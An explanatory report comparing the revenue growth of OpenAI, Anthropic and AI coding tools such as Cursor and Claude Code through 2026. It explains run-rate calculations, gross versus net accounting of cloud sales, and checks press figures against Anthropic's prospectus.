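# Revenue growth at OpenAI, Anthropic and AI coding tools compared with the fastest earlier software and cloud companies

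## What is annualized revenue, and can the companies' figures be compared?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes the ChatGPT assistant and Anthropic makes Claude. Both sell monthly subscriptions and also charge for usage, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). A market has also grown for AI coding tools, which write and change software on a user's instructions. Many of the companies selling these tools pay OpenAI or Anthropic to use their models, so part of what customers spend on the tools is counted in the sales of both the toolmaker and the model developer.

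All of these businesses have grown very fast. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, and $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The first figure is from the prospectus Anthropic filed to list its shares, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The second is from the amended prospectus, reported a week later in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

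These revenue figures bear on the debate about AI takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities, and perhaps the economy, grow much faster than before. One common argument for expecting AI to change the economy slowly is that companies take a long time to adopt it. Even if a model can do most of an insurance clerk's work, the insurer still has to discover this, approve the spending, connect the model to its records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganize the office. If ordinary companies need ten or twenty years for that, AI labour earns little in the meantime, however capable it is. Revenue is one of the few direct measures of whether companies are that slow, because it counts what buyers have paid.

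Revenue is an imperfect measure of how useful AI models are. A buyer may get far more out of a model than it costs, or nothing at all. Price cuts lower revenue even while use rises. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic put the effect of price reductions and discounts at about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The work models do inside the labs on the next generation of models earns no revenue, though it may matter more to a takeoff than anything customers buy.

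The prospectus puts the value of the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced that figure to a note defining it as knowledge workers' wages. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue times four is about $68 billion, or 0.17% of $40 trillion. Because revenue is still tiny compared with those wages, the argument is mostly about how fast it is growing, which depends a good deal on what one counts.

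### How a run rate works

News stories use "revenue" for several different quantities. Recognized revenue, the figure in a company's accounts, is what the company earned in a stated past period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the company recognizes $100 a month as it delivers the service.

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is a company's revenue over a recent short period, usually four weeks or a month, scaled up to a full year. It equals the revenue the company would take in over the next year if the pace stayed the same.

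ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is a term from subscription software. Strictly, it means the yearly value of the subscriptions active on one date, so 1,000 customers paying $50 a month give an ARR of $600,000. Subscriptions tend to renew, so next month's income is fairly predictable. AI companies often use the term loosely for any run rate, including one based on metered use, which a customer can stop at any time. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observed that private companies' methods for calculating ARR are so opaque that the figure is easy to attack.

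To annualize its revenue, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds a month of subscription income multiplied by 12. It uses 13 because thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days. Willison (2026) quoted this description in May 2026 from Reuters Breakingviews, whose columnist had it from an unnamed person, and Cape Fear Advisors noted that the prospectus has the same definition. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarized reporting by The Information, OpenAI uses a similar method, multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13.

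In a hypothetical example, a company's customers used $10 million worth of tokens in the last 28 days, and its subscribers paid $5 million for the month.

Run rate = ($10 million × 13) + ($5 million × 12) = $190 million

The company has not earned $190 million, and if it is growing it has earned much less. Another invented company has revenue of $1 million in January and grows 20% a month. By December it earns $7.4 million a month, a run rate of $89 million, but its revenue for the whole year is $40 million. If it grew 10% a month instead, its December run rate would be $34 million and its revenue for the year would be $21 million. With no growth, the two figures are equal, and for a shrinking company the run rate is lower than the year's revenue.

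If revenue grows smoothly and multiplies by G over a year, the run rate at the end of the year exceeds that year's revenue by a factor of G × ln(G) / (G − 1). This factor is 1.14 for a company growing 30% a year, which hardly matters, but 2.6 for one growing tenfold. Comparing an AI lab's run rate with an older company's annual revenue therefore overstates the lab's relative size by a factor of two or more.

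Annualizing revenue from a short window also magnifies accidental spending. Willison (2026), in a post on Anthropic's fundraising that May, repeated an Axios anecdote in which an anonymous AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to put usage limits on employees' Claude licences. The story may be wrong, but if all of that spending fell in one 28-day window, Anthropic's formula would add $6.5 billion to its run rate, and that amount would disappear once the client set a limit.

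### Who counts the cloud provider's share

Both labs sell partly through the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing over the internet. A business that already has an Amazon account can buy access to Claude there. It pays Amazon, which keeps a share.

Suppose the business pays $100 and the provider keeps $15 (an invented share). Under gross reporting, the lab records $100 of revenue and $15 of expense. Under net reporting, it records $85 of revenue and no expense. The lab keeps $85 either way, so its profit is the same even though its reported revenue differs.

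Anthropic reports gross revenue, recording the full $100 and listing the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* placed that expense under sales and marketing.

OpenAI's revenue figures are only partly net. According to an early 2026 report in The Decoder, OpenAI counts only its 20% cut of sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. So $100 spent on OpenAI's models there adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while $100 spent on Claude through Azure adds $100 to Anthropic's. But OpenAI also owed Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, and it reported its revenue before subtracting that payment.

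The choice between the two treatments depends on whether the seller is the principal or an agent. A travel agent who sells a $500 flight records only the commission as revenue, because the airline provides the flight. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test is who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud companies as its distributors. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure. McKenna thinks two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator. Both labs comply with GAAP, the American accounting rules.

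The two published estimates of how much gross reporting adds to Anthropic's run rate are far apart, and both come from people with an interest in the answer. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called the run rate "inflated" in an internal memo described in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She attributed about $8 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion to the accounting. Gizmodo pointed out that this left $22 billion, just below OpenAI's own reported $24 billion. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances later told Axios that net reporting would cut the figure by only 6 to 10%.

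The prospectus allows a rough check. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Anthropic's expenses for sales, marketing and partnerships rose to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, from $120 million a year earlier, and that the company attributed $2.7 billion of the increase to fees for channel partners. Those fees equal about 17% of the half's $16.3 billion in revenue, which is more than the source close to Anthropic allowed and less than the 27% in the memo. The estimate could be too high, because "channel partners" may include consultancies that resell or install Claude, or too low, because some of what the cloud companies receive may be counted in the separate line for computing costs.

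Whether a company reports revenue gross or net affects its growth rate less than its size, because reporting gross every year inflates both the first year and the last. Anthropic's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. With all channel fees subtracted from both periods, it was roughly 12 times. Gross reporting exaggerates the growth because the fees have grown faster than sales, but revenue grew very quickly by either measure.

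### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

The difference between the methods caused public confusion in the autumn of 2026. In August, the press put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg's figure, warned that the two labs might calculate their figures differently. In September, many outlets reported $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills (2026) reported $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

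OpenAI's apparent loss of $20 billion of sales in a month came from a difference in how the sales were counted. Investors had wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI had "grossed up" its own by adding back the partner sales that it normally leaves out. The press then reported this figure without mentioning the adjustment. In a memo in April, OpenAI had criticized Anthropic for "grossing up" its revenue.

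Because both of OpenAI's figures are available, readers can compare it with Anthropic on either basis. Anthropic's figure in the table is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full price of partner sales | $70 billion (press report) | $68 billion (filing, times four) |
| Partners' share left out | $50 billion (press report) | $61–64 billion, on the 6–10% from a source close to Anthropic |
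| | | $56 billion, on the 17% from the prospectus |
| | | $50 billion, on the 27% in OpenAI's memo |

OpenAI is slightly ahead in the first row, and Anthropic is level or ahead in the others. The order changes because of the terms of the partnerships. If OpenAI still keeps only a fifth of each Azure sale, switching to gross reporting multiplies its reported revenue from those sales by five, and about $25 billion a year in Azure sales would account for the whole $20 billion. Anthropic's partners keep a much smaller part of each sale, so switching methods changes its total less. If OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its direct sales, its figure in the lower rows is also not fully net.

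In the summer, when the reported run rates were $65 billion and $40 billion, Axios reasonably wrote that accounting differences did not explain the whole gap. By October, accounting differences could explain most or all of the remaining gap. The two companies are similar in size, and a ranking based on a difference of about 20% means little.

### Testing the run rates against the accounts

Until Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, outsiders could rely only on the company's announcements and leaks, and some people did not believe them. Willison recorded that Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the AI industry, was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion run rate Anthropic announced in April. Willison thought such distrust was misplaced, because Anthropic had put these numbers in its fundraising announcements, and lying to investors who had just invested $65 billion would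 be securities fraud. The company also knew that the real figures would come out when it filed to list its shares.

A milder and better objection is that even an honest run rate leaves out important information. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the filing, an analyst listed what was still missing: audited earnings, the gross margin, how much revenue came from the largest customers, and how much usage customers had committed to by contract.

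The filing's revenue figures provide a direct test of the run rates. If the run rates were sound, four times a quarter's recognized revenue should be close to the run rate in the middle of that quarter, above the run rate at its start and below the one at its end.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recognized revenue (filing) | Times four | Run rates stated for dates nearby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion on 12 February; over $30 billion on 6 April (company statements) |
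| Second | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | over $30 billion on 6 April; over $47 billion in May (company statements) |
| Third | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion | over $65 billion at the end of July (press report) |

The second quarter gives the clearest comparison between run rate and reported revenue. Anthropic announced at the end of May that its run rate had crossed $47 billion earlier that month, roughly the middle of the quarter. SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated at the time that this was equivalent to $11.75 billion a quarter. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $11.555 billion for the quarter, less than 2% lower.

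Anthropic's first-quarter revenue is also consistent with its run rates. Multiplied by four, it falls between the February and April figures, as it should. Anthropic also gave a run rate of about $9 billion for the end of 2025. If each of the three run rates describes the four weeks before its date, and revenue grew smoothly in between, revenue for the quarter comes to about $4.7 billion, which matches the accounts. The match is this close partly by luck, since the company rounded its figures, but a run rate inflated by 25% or 50% would have produced a noticeable discrepancy.

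Anthropic sustained July's annualized revenue of $65 billion through the rest of the third quarter, with modest growth. If July brought in a twelfth of $65 billion, or $5.4 billion, then August and September must have averaged about $5.8 billion each to reach the quarter's total, a pace of $69 billion a year. The July figure looked more doubtful when it appeared, because it was so far above the second quarter's pace of about $46 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* compared the two and concluded that July's revenue must have been far higher than that of the months before.

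The filing contradicted the sceptics on the narrow question of whether Anthropic's sales existed at the scale it announced. April's $30 billion figure is consistent with the accounts for the periods before and after it. The filing also established how Anthropic calculates its run rate and that it books sales through cloud marketplaces gross. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) made the gross booking its headline on the day of the filing.

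The first version of Anthropic's S-1 had full accounts only to the end of June and gave third-quarter revenue as a ratio, 86 times the revenue of the last quarter of 2024. Some readers took this as an attempt to hide a weak quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the standard of a prospectus, that anyone could calculate the figure from the ratio, and that the next amendment would probably include it. The ratio gives $16.9 billion, and the 2 November amendment reported $16.956 billion. The amendment still leaves the run rate for 31 October blank.

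A prospectus is stronger evidence than a press release because American law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus. However, the 2026 quarterly figures are interim, and Rijo noted that no auditor has signed off on them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy. Past revenue also cannot show how much of this usage customers will keep paying for.

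Press reports based on leaked documents or unnamed people rank below filings and company statements, but they have been more accurate than one might expect. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's figures of $4.73 billion for the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion for the second, and the filing matched both. In mid-October, Reuters reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter, within 1% of the final number. The report that misled people was the $70 billion figure for OpenAI, a run rate given without a definition, so nobody outside the company knew what it included.

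Unlike Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's have not been confirmed by a public prospectus. The $50 billion comes from press reporting, so it is less certain than Anthropic's numbers.

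## How fast did OpenAI and Anthropic grow from 2023 to 2026?

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2022 revenue at $28 million, including ChatGPT's first month. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion. Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023, and its run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

OpenAI's revenue run rate doubled about every seven months from the end of 2023 until September 2026, and then did not grow for two months. Anthropic has grown much less steadily. In 2026 alone, its doubling time ranged from under two months to more than a year.

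### OpenAI

Most of the early figures come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI and employs You and Bye. It collects company announcements, remarks by executives and press reports, and rates each entry "Confident" or "Likely". It warns that no single entry is completely reliable. Some entries are run rates, some are ARR, and a few are a quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

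Epoch AI gives two figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2023. One table lists $1.6 billion on 30 December, while a later analysis starts from $2 billion on the same date and reaches $13 billion in August 2025. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* gives $5 billion for the start of 2025, and Efrati's *‘AI Native’ Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue* gives $10 billion for the middle of that year.

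OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025, about $21 billion, is the $30 billion that You and Bye give for the two companies together minus Anthropic's share of about $9 billion. For February 2026, Autobound put OpenAI past $25 billion. In August, Axios reported that co-founder Greg Brockman had given a figure of $40 billion in an internal message. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* carried a Reuters report on what OpenAI told its investors in the autumn. The most recent number is from Forlini (2026), whose *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources.

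| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2023 | $210 million | Public reports, collected by Epoch AI |
| August 2023 | $1 billion | Public reports, collected by Epoch AI |
| End of 2023 | $1.6 billion or $2 billion | Public reports, collected by Epoch AI |
| June 2024 | $3.4 billion | Public reports, collected by Epoch AI |
| September 2024 | $4 billion | Public reports, collected by Epoch AI |
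| Start of 2025 | $5 billion | Public reports, collected by Epoch AI |
| May 2025 | $10 billion | Press report |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | Public reports, collected by Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion | Calculated from the combined total |
| Late February 2026 | over $25 billion | Secondhand report |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | Press report of an internal message |
| September 2026 | almost $50 billion | Press report of a statement to investors |
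| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report, anonymous sources |

All the 2026 figures exclude the partners' share of cloud sales, so the $70 billion that the press reported in September does not belong in this series.

Two formulas turn such a table into growth rates. For any two dates:

Growth per year = (later figure ÷ earlier figure)^(12 ÷ months between them)

Doubling time = months between them × ln(2) ÷ ln(later figure ÷ earlier figure)

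OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to almost $50 billion at the end of September 2026, a factor of about 25 in 33 months. On average, it multiplied by 3.2 each year (an increase of 220%) and doubled every 7.1 months. If the starting figure is $1.6 billion instead, the doubling time is 6.6 months.

OpenAI's revenue grew at a nearly constant pace until August 2026, doubling every 7.0 months from the end of 2023 to August 2025 and every 7.4 months over the following year. Had that trend continued, revenue would have reached about $61 billion at the end of November 2026. According to the report that Forlini relayed, the actual $50 billion was about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. That puts those expectations at about $62 billion, so OpenAI had apparently planned for the trend to continue.

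No public accounts exist to verify these numbers, but OpenAI's run rates can be partly checked against its reported revenue. Press reports put its recognized revenue for 2025 at about $13.1 billion. If revenue had grown smoothly between the run rates in the table, the total would have been about $12 billion, so the run rates look slightly low for 2025, if anything.

### Anthropic

Figures for Anthropic's early run rate conflict. Epoch AI lists $100 million in October 2023, but Futurum Group gives $87 million for January 2024. Both can be right only if sales fell over the winter. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $41 million for 2023, which is what it would have brought in if its run rate had grown by a constant percentage each month, from $15 million to $87 million over the year. If the run rate had already reached $100 million in early October, Anthropic would have brought in $25 million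 in the last three months even without further growth, leaving only $16 million for the first nine. That is possible for such a new business, but the $87 million figure fits the accounts more easily.

The usual figure for Anthropic's annual run rate at the end of 2024 is $1 billion, while Epoch AI lists $875 million for 8 January 2025. In the accounts, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, so Anthropic earned about $197 million in the last quarter of 2024, a pace of $790 million a year. If growth was smooth from there to the $1.2 billion that Epoch AI lists for late February 2025, the run rate at the end of December would have been about $950 million.

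A third disagreement is over Anthropic's run rate in July 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* put it at $4 billion, and Epoch AI put it at $5 billion. Both are probably correct, because Anthropic was growing so quickly. Its recognized revenue in the quarters on either side implies a run rate of about $4.2 billion on 1 July and $5.0 billion on 31 July.

From the end of 2025, the series relies mainly on Anthropic's own dated announcements, several of which Willison (2026) collected. The last entry comes from the second amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 10 November and gave a run rate of about $81 billion for 31 October. Anthropic had left that figure blank in the first amendment. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculated that the run rate had been about $71 billion a month earlier. Sacra, a firm that researches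 private companies, had estimated $80 billion for October in its profile *Anthropic* before the official figure appeared.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | $100 million | Public reports, collected by Epoch AI |
| January 2024 | $87 million | Analyst firm |
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion | Analyst firm |
| 11 March 2025 | $1.4 billion | Public reports, collected by Epoch AI |
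| May 2025 | $3 billion | Press report |
| July 2025 | $4–5 billion | Press report; Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Company statement |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Company statement |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | Analyst firm |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | Company statement |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Company statement |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | Press report |
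| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | Calculated by Ehsan |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | Filing |

The doubling time in early 2026 was extraordinarily short. From the end of 2025 to 6 April is 96 days, in which the run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion:

Doubling time = 96 days × 0.693 ÷ ln(30 ÷ 9) = 55 days

Over the next five or six weeks, until the run rate crossed $47 billion in May, the doubling time was still about two months. Nobody could have expected the first quarter's pace to last, because a full year of it would have multiplied Anthropic's revenue almost a hundredfold, to nearly $900 billion by the end of 2026.

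It did not. From the middle of May to the end of July the doubling time was 5.4 months. From the end of July to the end of October, the run rate rose by a quarter, from $65 billion to $81 billion, and the doubling time was 9.5 months. (With Sacra's estimate of $80 billion it comes to ten.)

Anthropic's growth was very uneven over those last three months. Its run rate rose by only $6 billion in August and September combined, a doubling time of nearly 16 months. In October alone it rose by $10 billion, which brought the doubling time back to 5.4 months, as fast as in early summer. An estimate of the company's recent growth would therefore have been much lower at the start of October than a month later.

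One month's run rate deserves little weight, however, because Anthropic calculates it by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, and these four weeks were unusually busy. Anthropic warns in the filing that holidays can affect the figure and that it may include sales to customers later found to have broken the company's rules. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that such customers brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) noted that the run rate relies on internal data that no outsider has verified.

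### Anthropic's revenue by quarter

Recognized revenue is less sensitive to a single good month, and enough of it is now public to follow Anthropic through eight quarters. Sacra reports $4.585 billion for 2025 and $2.545 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth quarter. Ehsan reports $1.382 billion for the third quarter, and Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, report $787 million for the second, from documents for investors. Subtracting both from the nine-month total leaves $376 million for the first quarter. The first two quarters total $1.16 billion, in line with the $1.2 billion for the half-year that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, took from the filing.

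| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth, 2024 | $0.197 billion | | |
| First, 2025 | $0.376 billion | 91% | 3.2 months |
| Second, 2025 | $0.787 billion | 109% | 2.8 months |
| Third, 2025 | $1.382 billion | 76% | 3.7 months |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.040 billion | 48% | 5.3 months |
| First, 2026 | $4.731 billion | 132% | 2.5 months |
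| Second, 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144% | 2.3 months |
| Third, 2026 | $16.956 billion | 47% | 5.4 months |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Growth had also slowed over the second half of 2025, to 48% in the last quarter, before picking up again in January. Revenue rose by $0.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, compared with $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

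The quarterly doubling time of 5.4 months is shorter than the 9.5 months from the run rates because the two cover different periods. Growth from the second quarter to the third is roughly growth from mid-May to mid-August, which includes the fast growth of late spring and early summer. The run rates from July to October exclude it. If growth continues at its July-to-October rate, revenue will rise by less than 47% from the third quarter to the fourth.

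OpenAI has not published enough numbers to make a table like this one. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $13.1 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion, but by the end of the year its run rate was only a little more than twice Anthropic's.

### Epoch AI's trend lines

A growth rate calculated from two dates depends heavily on the choice of dates, so Epoch AI has fitted trends to all the available data points. The usual method is to plot the logarithm of revenue against time. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line, and the slope of the best-fitting line gives the growth rate.

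Epoch AI analyzed OpenAI's revenue up to August 2025 and compared a model with one constant growth rate to a model in which the rate changes once. The second model always fits at least as closely, but it also scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each added parameter. Epoch AI estimated that the change came at the end of 2023, and that revenue grew by a factor of 13.8 a year before it (90% interval 9.5 to 20.0) and 3.2 a year after it (3.0 to 3.4).

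A later analysis by Epoch AI compared the two companies. It started each series when the company first reported a run rate of $1 billion, because percentage growth from a tiny base is not very informative. On the fitted trends, OpenAI's revenue multiplied by 3.4 a year (90% interval 3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's by 10 (8 to 12). The trends accounted for nearly all the variation in the data, with an R² of 0.99 for OpenAI and 0.98 for Anthropic. Such a close fit is unsurprising, because almost any series that multiplies several times over in a short period will lie near a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

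Epoch AI also found what it called weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed. A trend line with a bend in July 2025, after which revenue grew sevenfold a year, fit the data moderately better than a straight line, with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. Anthropic's accounts, which were not public then, confirm the slowdown and show a similar growth rate after it. Recognized revenue grew at a rate of 16-fold a year between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, and 6.7-fold a year over the following two quarters.

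Both slopes gave forecasts for 2026 that were much too low. Starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025, growth of 10 times a year leads to $34 billion at the end of July and $61 billion at the end of October. Growth of 7 times a year leads to $28 billion and $46 billion. The actual figures were $65 billion and $81 billion. The intervals around the slopes reflect only the scatter of past points around the line, so they could not account for a change in the growth rate. Epoch AI noted this limitation at the time, but it stressed the risk that growth would slow.

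### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue would catch up with OpenAI's in August 2026, at about $43 billion each, if Anthropic's grew 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. The 90% interval ran from February 2026 to April 2027. If Anthropic's grew 7-fold a year instead, the estimated date moved to December 2026.

On the figures the companies themselves use, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in March or the first days of April 2026. A chart by Voronoi (2026), based on Epoch AI's data, showed OpenAI ahead in early 2026, with $24 billion to Anthropic's $19 billion, and the Anthropic figure was for March. On 6 April Anthropic announced that it had passed $30 billion. An estimate by You and Bye puts the two companies together at about $55 billion at the end of the first quarter, which leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI.

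If the cloud partners' share is left out for both companies, Anthropic overtook OpenAI slightly later, by a few weeks at most. Subtracting 17%, the estimate based on the prospectus, from Anthropic's $30 billion puts the two companies level at the start of April. Subtracting the 27% that OpenAI alleged leaves Anthropic still behind, at $22 billion. By the middle of May, Anthropic was ahead with either deduction, at $34–39 billion against slightly under $30 billion for OpenAI, if OpenAI grew steadily between its spring and August figures. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* fits this timing. It relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic had "recently" overtaken OpenAI, at a time when Anthropic's run rate was about $40 billion.

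The lead may not have been continuous. In September, with partner sales counted in full for both companies, OpenAI's $70 billion was nearly equal to Anthropic's $71 billion. OpenAI's own revenue has been flat since then. If its partner sales have also changed little, Anthropic led by $81 billion to about $70 billion at the end of October.

### The two companies together

Some of Anthropic's growth came from customers switching from OpenAI. When a software company moves its programmers from OpenAI's models to Claude, Anthropic's revenue goes up, but total spending on AI does not. A newcomer overtaking a larger rival can therefore grow for a while at a rate the whole market could never match. In August 2026, You and Bye added the two companies' revenues together so that switching between them would not count as growth.

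OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. It grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. In 2026 it grew by a factor of 3.5 in about seven and a half months, equivalent to a factor of 7.5 over a full year. The doubling time fell from 7.4 months in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025 and 4.1 in 2026.

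The rise in the combined growth rate is better evidence of faster growth than Anthropic's series alone. OpenAI was the larger company until the spring of 2026, and its growth rate was steady. Part of the increase in the combined rate from 2024 to 2025 came from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, becoming a larger share of the total, which raises the combined rate even if neither company speeds up. This effect cannot explain all of the increase in 2026, because Anthropic grew faster in the first half of that year than it had in 2025, while OpenAI kept to its trend.

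Adding the two figures mixes two ways of counting revenue, and Anthropic's fuller count affects the total more as its share rises. But subtracting 17% from all of Anthropic's figures only lowers the combined growth between the start of 2026 and the end of October from 4.4 times to 4.1 times. The total also leaves out smaller developers and Google, whose AI sales are hard to separate from the rest of its business. You and Bye found that every other company devoted to developing models had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, so including the smaller developers would change little.

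You and Bye wrote in August that growth might already be slowing within the year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again. They advised against taking these calculations literally because the underlying dates and amounts are uncertain.

Figures published since then are consistent with this. The two companies' combined run rate was $131 billion at the end of October, $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI, if OpenAI's run rate was the same then as in September and November. The combined figure was $105 billion in mid-August, so it grew at a rate of about 2.9 times a year, doubling in nearly eight months, which is close to the pace of 2024. Over the first ten months of 2026, combined revenue still grew at a rate of 5.9 times a year, faster than in 2025.

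## How fast did AI coding tools grow?

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, reached a revenue run rate of $1 billion in November 2025, nine months after its first release. Anthropic as a whole had taken about two years from its first sales to reach that level. Cursor, a rival tool from the start-up Anysphere, grew from $100 million to $1 billion in ten months and to about $4 billion by the following summer.

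### From finishing lines to running projects

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, came out as a preview in 2021. It works inside a code editor and suggests how to finish the line or function the developer is typing. Later tools added a chat panel that could explain or rewrite code.

An agent takes on a whole task. If a developer asks it to fix a login error, it searches the project, edits the relevant files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* credits Claude Code and Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, with moving the market from help inside the editor to agents that complete whole tasks. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, Cursor's new agent window can run dozens or even hundreds of agents in parallel, and the company said a small team using agents had rewritten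 that window in weeks instead of months.

Agents also changed how coding tools are priced. Completing a line of code takes few tokens, but an agent can work for an hour and use millions. Cursor began with a fixed monthly price per seat, $20 for individuals and $40 for businesses, according to Sacra. It now has plans at $20, $60 and $200, according to Amplifying, and ties the amount of use to the per-token prices that the labs charge other software companies. The $20 plan buys roughly 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-priced model, according to a summary on the jobs site Simplify. That is about 9 cents a request, and an agent can take many requests to finish one task.

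### The revenue figures

Komo's *How much has Anysphere raised?* and Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* give most of Cursor's milestones. Anthropic itself reported the February figure for Claude Code, and the estimate for OpenAI's Codex comes from Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*.

| Date | Cursor | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 or January 2025 | $100 million | | |
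| March 2025 | $200 million | | |
| June 2025 | $500 million | | |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | about $1.25 billion at most (calculated) | |
| January 2026 | | | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | over $2.5 billion | |
| May or June 2026 | about $4 billion | | |
| 14 August to 30 September 2026 | $4.6 billion (calculated) | | |

Claude Code's run rate at the end of 2025 is inferred from Anthropic's statement on 12 February that it had more than doubled since the start of the year. Claude Code and Cursor were about level in late 2025, when Sacra says Claude Code moved ahead, and Claude Code had a clear lead only in February. Claude Code's weekly users also doubled in the first six weeks of 2026, so most of the growth came from new users rather than higher spending per user.

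The February figure is old for a product growing this fast. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private firms, was still using it in the second quarter, adding "and growing". In February, Claude Code made up 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate. If that share had held, Claude Code's own run rate would have reached about $14 billion by the end of October, but the share may have risen or fallen a good deal.

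Run rates for Claude Code and Codex are also less clear-cut than Cursor's, because Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions include these tools along with ordinary chat. Each lab chooses how much of a $20 subscription to count as coding revenue.

Cursor's latest figure comes from a securities filing. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, and the purchase took effect on 14 August, as The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reported. In its next quarterly filing, according to 凤凰网, SpaceX disclosed that Cursor had brought in $608 million between that date and the end of September. The period is 48 days long:

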